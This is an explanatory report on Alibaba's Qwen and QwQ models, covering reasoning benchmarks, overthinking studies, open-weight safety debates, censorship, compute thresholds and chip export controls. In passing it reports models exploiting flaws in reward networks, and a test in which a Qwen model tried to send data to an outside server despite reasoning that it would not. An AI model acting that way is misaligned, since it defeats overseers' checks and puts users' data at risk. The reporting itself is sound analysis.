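DeepSeek's model was the strongest of the three. DeepSeek (2024) reported results at o1-preview's level on AIME and MATH, and a user who commented on *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* found similar results in informal tests of competition problems. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* called the model the first based on DeepSeek's promise of an open release. People could then use it only through DeepSeek's website, with a limit of 50 messages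 a day, and *Reasoning Revealed* noted that DeepSeek had given neither a date nor licence terms for the release.

Marco-o1 is the strongest evidence against calling QwQ the first open reasoning model. It came from Alibaba's international e-commerce business, not the Qwen team, and anyone could download it before QwQ was released. Zhao, Yin and colleagues (2024) also explained in *Marco-o1* how they made it. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on about 60,000 examples, three quarters of them from Open-O1, an earlier open project. They then added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a solution and favours the most promising, judged by the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote.

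The resulting model, Marco-o1, was much weaker than o1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that it showed o1's style of reasoning but fell short of its performance. On grade-school mathematics, fine-tuning alone raised the English score from 84.0% to 85.6% but lowered the Chinese score from 76.8% to 71.2%, a drop they attributed to their English training examples. With tree search, the best scores were 90.4% in English and 82.4% in Chinese, though the team warned that using the model's confidence to guide the search made the results quite random.

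Skywork, the AI group of the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, fine-tuned its 8B model from Meta's Llama 3.1. The Skywork model also competed with ordinary models of similar size, not with o1-preview.

QwQ was therefore not the first Chinese reasoning model, nor the first downloadable o1-style model. OODA Loop's *Alibaba releases an 'open' challenger to OpenAI's o1 reasoning model* claimed more narrowly that QwQ was the first rival to o1 available to download under a permissive licence. This holds if "rival" means a model with reported scores close to o1-preview's in competition mathematics, which Marco-o1 and Skywork's model did not have. The claim covers only the weights, and Alibaba disclosed more about how it made Marco-o1 than about how it made QwQ.

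### What others did with QwQ

Because Apache 2.0 places no limits on a model's outputs, other developers could train on QwQ's reasoning. In January 2025, the NovaSky team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1-32B-Preview. The team collected about 17,000 examples with solutions written by QwQ, discarded those with wrong answers, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the rest. This raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 43.3%, close to QwQ's score. NovaSky said the training run cost under $450 and published the data and code. That figure excludes what Alibaba had spent on QwQ and Qwen2.5, but the project showed how cheaply others could copy a reasoning style once they could see a capable model's full reasoning.

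Visible reasoning also let researchers measure the waste seen in the parentheses puzzle. Chen and colleagues at Tencent and Shanghai Jiao Tong University called it overthinking. When asked for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ gave 13 solutions, some using binary or Roman numerals. It reached the right answer after 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total.

To measure this more generally, they divided the number of tokens QwQ needed to first reach a correct answer by the total it wrote, counting problems it never solved as zero. The average was 41.9% on elementary-school problems and 52.3% on MATH-500, so QwQ wasted a larger share of its tokens on the easier problems. They found similar figures for DeepSeek-R1. When either model reached a correct answer, its first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time.

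The later solutions still have some value. Wrong first answers can't be identified in advance, and a gain on even a few percent of problems matters on a test where QwQ led the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct by 6.2 points. But much of the extra text was unnecessary. Chen and colleagues had QwQ write several answers to each problem, then trained it to prefer shorter correct ones that still included some checking. On MATH-500, this cut its output by 48.6% without reducing accuracy.

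QwQ and R1 could spend too long on easy problems, but on harder ones *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) found that they dropped promising ideas too early. They changed approach more often in answers that turned out wrong, frequently with the word "alternatively". *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) later tested a simpler remedy on QwQ and other models, which was to stop them from writing words such as "wait". Overthinking persisted in later models, and *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) was still measuring it on simple questions in October 2025.

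### DeepSeek-R1 and the full QwQ

DeepSeek kept its promise in January 2025 by releasing the weights of R1 under the permissive MIT licence. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* noted that the terms also allowed training new models on R1's outputs. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME 2024, about the same as the full o1. More importantly for other developers, DeepSeek explained how it had trained the model.

In its key experiment, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple rules rewarded a correct final answer and the requested format. GRPO, the method Alibaba had used for Qwen2.5, then made the better answers more likely. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to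 seven times as common.

The habits QwQ showed in its puzzle can therefore emerge from rewarding correct answers alone. DeepSeek avoided process reward models, the first item on Alibaba's list of research directions, because it had found that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit the flaws of any network that scores it. DeepSeek's work showed that a developer could build a stronger model than QwQ without process reward models, but it doesn't reveal how Alibaba trained QwQ.

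DeepSeek's work also suggests a reason for QwQ's language mixing. R1-Zero had the same fault, which DeepSeek traced to a base model trained mainly on Chinese and English. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

Alibaba released the full QwQ-32B in March 2025, again under Apache 2.0 and based on Qwen2.5. The announcement, quoted by Willison (2025) in *QwQ-32B*, described its performance as comparable to that of R1, a model with about twenty times as many parameters, and credited reinforcement learning. This comparison slightly favors QwQ because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters on each token, though running R1 still requires enough memory for all 671 billion. *Compact Reasoning* reported that the new model beat R1 on some benchmarks and accepted inputs of up to 131,072 tokens, four times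 the preview's context. By October 2026, *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had reported 69.4% on AIME 2024 for a 4B Qwen3 model, compared with 50.0% for the preview, which is about eight times as large.

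## What did Qwen change in the debates over open-weight safety and export controls?

Alibaba's published safety results for Qwen2 fit in one small table, which shows the percentage of harmful responses from Qwen2-72B-Instruct, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral. Yang and colleagues collected prompts in several languages that tend to get past a model's refusals, then tested each model on them.

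| Topic | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | GPT-4 | Mixtral-8x22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal acts | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.87 |
| Fraud | 2.41 | 3.40 | 8.49 |
| Pornography | 22.91 | 23.63 | 33.82 |
| Privacy | 2.47 | 3.37 | 15.03 |

Qwen2 did better than Mixtral on every topic and about as well as GPT-4. Yang and colleagues did not report how many prompts they used, so the gaps of a point or less between Qwen2 and GPT-4 may be noise.

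The four topics leave out the dangers that most worried governments, such as help with making biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. The test also covered only the model as Alibaba released it. Anyone can remove its refusals by fine-tuning, so a low rate of harmful responses is weak evidence about what a modified copy would do. A more informative test would remove the refusals first, then measure how much the model helps with a dangerous task.

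At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks defining which risks they would consider intolerable. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) grades companies on their safety practices, not on how dangerous their models are. Its expert reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud a D-, the lowest grade of eight companies. Alibaba Cloud's score of 0.98 was close to DeepSeek's 1.02 and Meta's 1.10. Anthropic scored highest, at 2.67.

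Chinese developers rarely published even a small safety table. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that Alibaba and eight other Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, only nine of which had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

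### Political censorship

Qwen's political censorship is separate from its safety testing. China's rules for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, less than two weeks after the first Qwen licence. They require companies offering these services to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that undermines national unity. The rules do not cover services offered only abroad, but Alibaba also served Qwen models to the Chinese public and probably had little reason to train a separate version for foreign users.

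Willison (2024), in *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, summarised tests that the developer Leonard Lin ran days after Qwen2's release. Small changes in a prompt's wording greatly changed the model's answers. When asked about Taiwan's political status, the model answered that Taiwan had never been a country, but the prompt "tell me about Taiwan" produced a description of the island as self-governed since 1949.

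Lin also found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English on the same questions. Some of the Chinese answers were lectures or nationalist propaganda, so fewer refusals does not mean that the model was franker in Chinese. A slanted answer can be harder to notice than a refusal, particularly for a user who knows little about the subject.

QwQ behaved similarly when TechCrunch tried it at release, calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China and giving no answer about Tiananmen Square. Fine-tuning can apparently remove this behaviour along with other refusals. Lin tested some versions of Qwen2 from Dolphin, a series of fine-tuned models, and found little or no sign of the censorship.

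### Marginal risk

In July 2024, a month after Qwen2 came out, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, published its advice on whether to restrict open weights. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) relies on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already in circulation.

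The case for restricting open weights begins with the fact that nobody can recall them after release. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot monitor their copies, block a customer or fix a safeguard, as the developer of a closed model can. Mistral, for example, released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. NTIA also warned that evidence that a capability is seriously dangerous might emerge only after a model with that capability was public.

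Defenders of open weights could answer that the added risk was still small. NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. Open weights also let researchers without their own large models look for flaws and test fixes, as they did in using Qwen to study emergent misalignment. NTIA concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and how long open models take to match closed ones.

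By this standard, Qwen2-72B added little risk in June 2024, because Meta had already released a comparable 70B Llama model. Qwen also deserves less credit for safety research by the same reasoning, since researchers could have studied emergent misalignment in other model families. Qwen's smallest models did make that work cheaper, though.

The argument is weaker for QwQ. NTIA had singled out models that significantly improved at multi-step reasoning as a possible future source of risk. Four months later, Alibaba released a model built for multi-step reasoning that, by its own account, had only basic safety measures. No Western company offered comparable open weights. QwQ's strength in mathematics doesn't establish that it could help with weapons, but Alibaba published no test of whether it could.

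Judging models by marginal risk can also let the total risk keep growing when developers release them in quick succession, because each model can pass the test if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. NTIA anticipated part of this problem, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

### Restricting only American weights

NTIA's overview names seven organisations that release open weights, including Meta, Google and Mistral, and none is Chinese. Qwen made that list look out of date. A US restriction would stop Meta from publishing a model but would not bind Alibaba. If Alibaba's models are about as good, people who want open weights, including those with bad intentions, can switch to Qwen. The restriction would then drive users away from American companies without making the capability much harder to get.

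Supporters of restriction can reply that American releases helped Chinese developers catch up. Alibaba adapted Qwen's design from LLaMA, so withholding later American models might have slowed Qwen's successors. Supporters can also argue that restricting the most capable models allows time to prepare defences, even if a Chinese equivalent arrives months later. Both arguments depend on how far ahead the best American models are, and the second fails if a Chinese equivalent is already available.

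The risks have become less hypothetical. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

Open weights also let people process private data on their own machines, which NTIA counted as a benefit. The data is less protected if the model can use a network. The Canadian company Cohere reported that a Qwen model tried to send data to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing during a security test, although its reasoning had indicated that it would not (AsiaOne, *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*, 2026). Cohere competes with Alibaba, and one incident does not establish that anyone designed the behaviour. Still, a company can reduce the risk by blocking a model's access to outside servers.

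The US government has so far not restricted open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, reports that policymakers debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Training compute

Some rules for AI models apply only above a certain amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common estimate is

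training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Qwen2.5-72B has about 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion, or about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
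|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-72B | 3 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2-72B | 7 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | about 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and imposes extra safety duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The October 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Qwen2.5-72B's estimated training compute was just under the EU threshold and about one-thirteenth of the US one. The estimate leaves out fine-tuning and the computation that earlier Qwen models used to generate synthetic text. Another 29% would have put the total above the EU threshold, so it is not certain that the model was below it.

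Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's capability. Qwen2.5-72B roughly matched Meta's 405B model on MMLU with about a fifth of the compute, but only Meta's model was clearly above the EU threshold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would have covered Qwen2.5-72B, but also Qwen1.5-72B, which scored almost nine points lower on MMLU.

QwQ exposes another problem with compute thresholds. Training its 32B base model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but much of QwQ's advantage in mathematics came from later training, and Alibaba did not publish how much compute that used. Other developers then copied its reasoning style for a few hundred dollars. A threshold can still identify the largest training runs, but it misses smaller models trained on what those runs produce.

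### The chip rules

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rule covered chips, including Nvidia's A100, that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of links between chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for China that calculated as fast but had slower links. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes the October 2023 rules as an effort to close such loopholes. The 2023 rules also required a licence to supply the chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

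On 16 November 2023 Alibaba cancelled plans to spin off its cloud division, saying that the new, wider chip restrictions had made the division's prospects uncertain. Two weeks later the division released Qwen-72B.

Alibaba did not publish the type or number of chips it used for Qwen2.5, but about 8,000 A800s could have trained Qwen2.5-72B in three months. This rough estimate assumes that each chip ran at 40% of its top speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, and so performed about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Alibaba could therefore have trained the model on a modest share of chips bought legally before the rules tightened. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have needed more than the whole order for the same three months.

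### Did the controls fail?

Qwen's progress under the controls is open to several interpretations, which make different predictions.

| Interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The controls failed | Chinese developers keep up with American ones, and tighter rules make little difference |
| The controls act with a delay | Chinese developers fall further behind as their chips age and the largest training runs grow |
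| Efficiency and chips bought earlier explain Qwen | Chinese developers keep making strong models of modest size but struggle to match the largest training runs |

The last two claims are compatible, since a stock of older chips is one reason for a delay. The chip calculation supports both for 2024. It supports the first claim only if the export controls were meant to stop China from training models as good as Qwen2.5. If they were meant to prevent much larger training runs, Qwen2.5 is not a counterexample.

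Later changes in US policy make the predictions harder to test. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the system also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It did not cover open weights, so it would not have affected Qwen or Llama. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

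In January 2026 the US loosened its policy further by agreeing to consider, case by case, sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. If Chinese models have improved since then, the looser rules could be part of the reason.

The best available evidence on the predictions is how far open models trail closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. When they were released, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1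 was 130 days behind.

These lags show that Chinese developers are still behind, but the gap has not steadily widened as the delay interpretation predicts it would. Using its own index, Epoch AI found an average lag of about four months since January 2026.

Other measurements show conflicting trends. *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 tests, found the smallest gap around January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months around December 2024 and has since narrowed. It matched DeepSeek's V3 model with Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, whereas SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* put V3 almost level with GPT-4o, from May 2024. The choice of tests changed V3's estimated lag by about two months, a large difference compared with a total lag of three or four months.

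The 17-test comparison also found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train on. Raschka's figures may therefore be too favorable to open models if those models are better prepared for well-known tests. If AI progress speeds up, the same lag in months can mean a larger difference in ability.

Even a precise measurement of the lag would not isolate the effect of the chip rules. American open models trail closed ones too, though their developers don't face those rules, and some of China's best models, including several of Alibaba's, are closed. Chinese developers can also learn from American models' outputs and published methods, which could keep the lag short even if chips are scarce. The lag might have been shorter without the controls.

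The newest rule addresses a gap in the earlier ones, under which Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), said it was acting to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. The need for such a rule suggests that chips were scarce enough inside China to make renting abroad worthwhile.

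Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chip suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-owned companies with computing power above a set limit, equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many H100s could still train a model like Qwen2.5-72B in about ten months, so the rule mainly constrains larger projects. It also formally removed most of the January 2025 rule, including the control on closed weights. Data centres already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, so any effect on the gap will take longer to appear.
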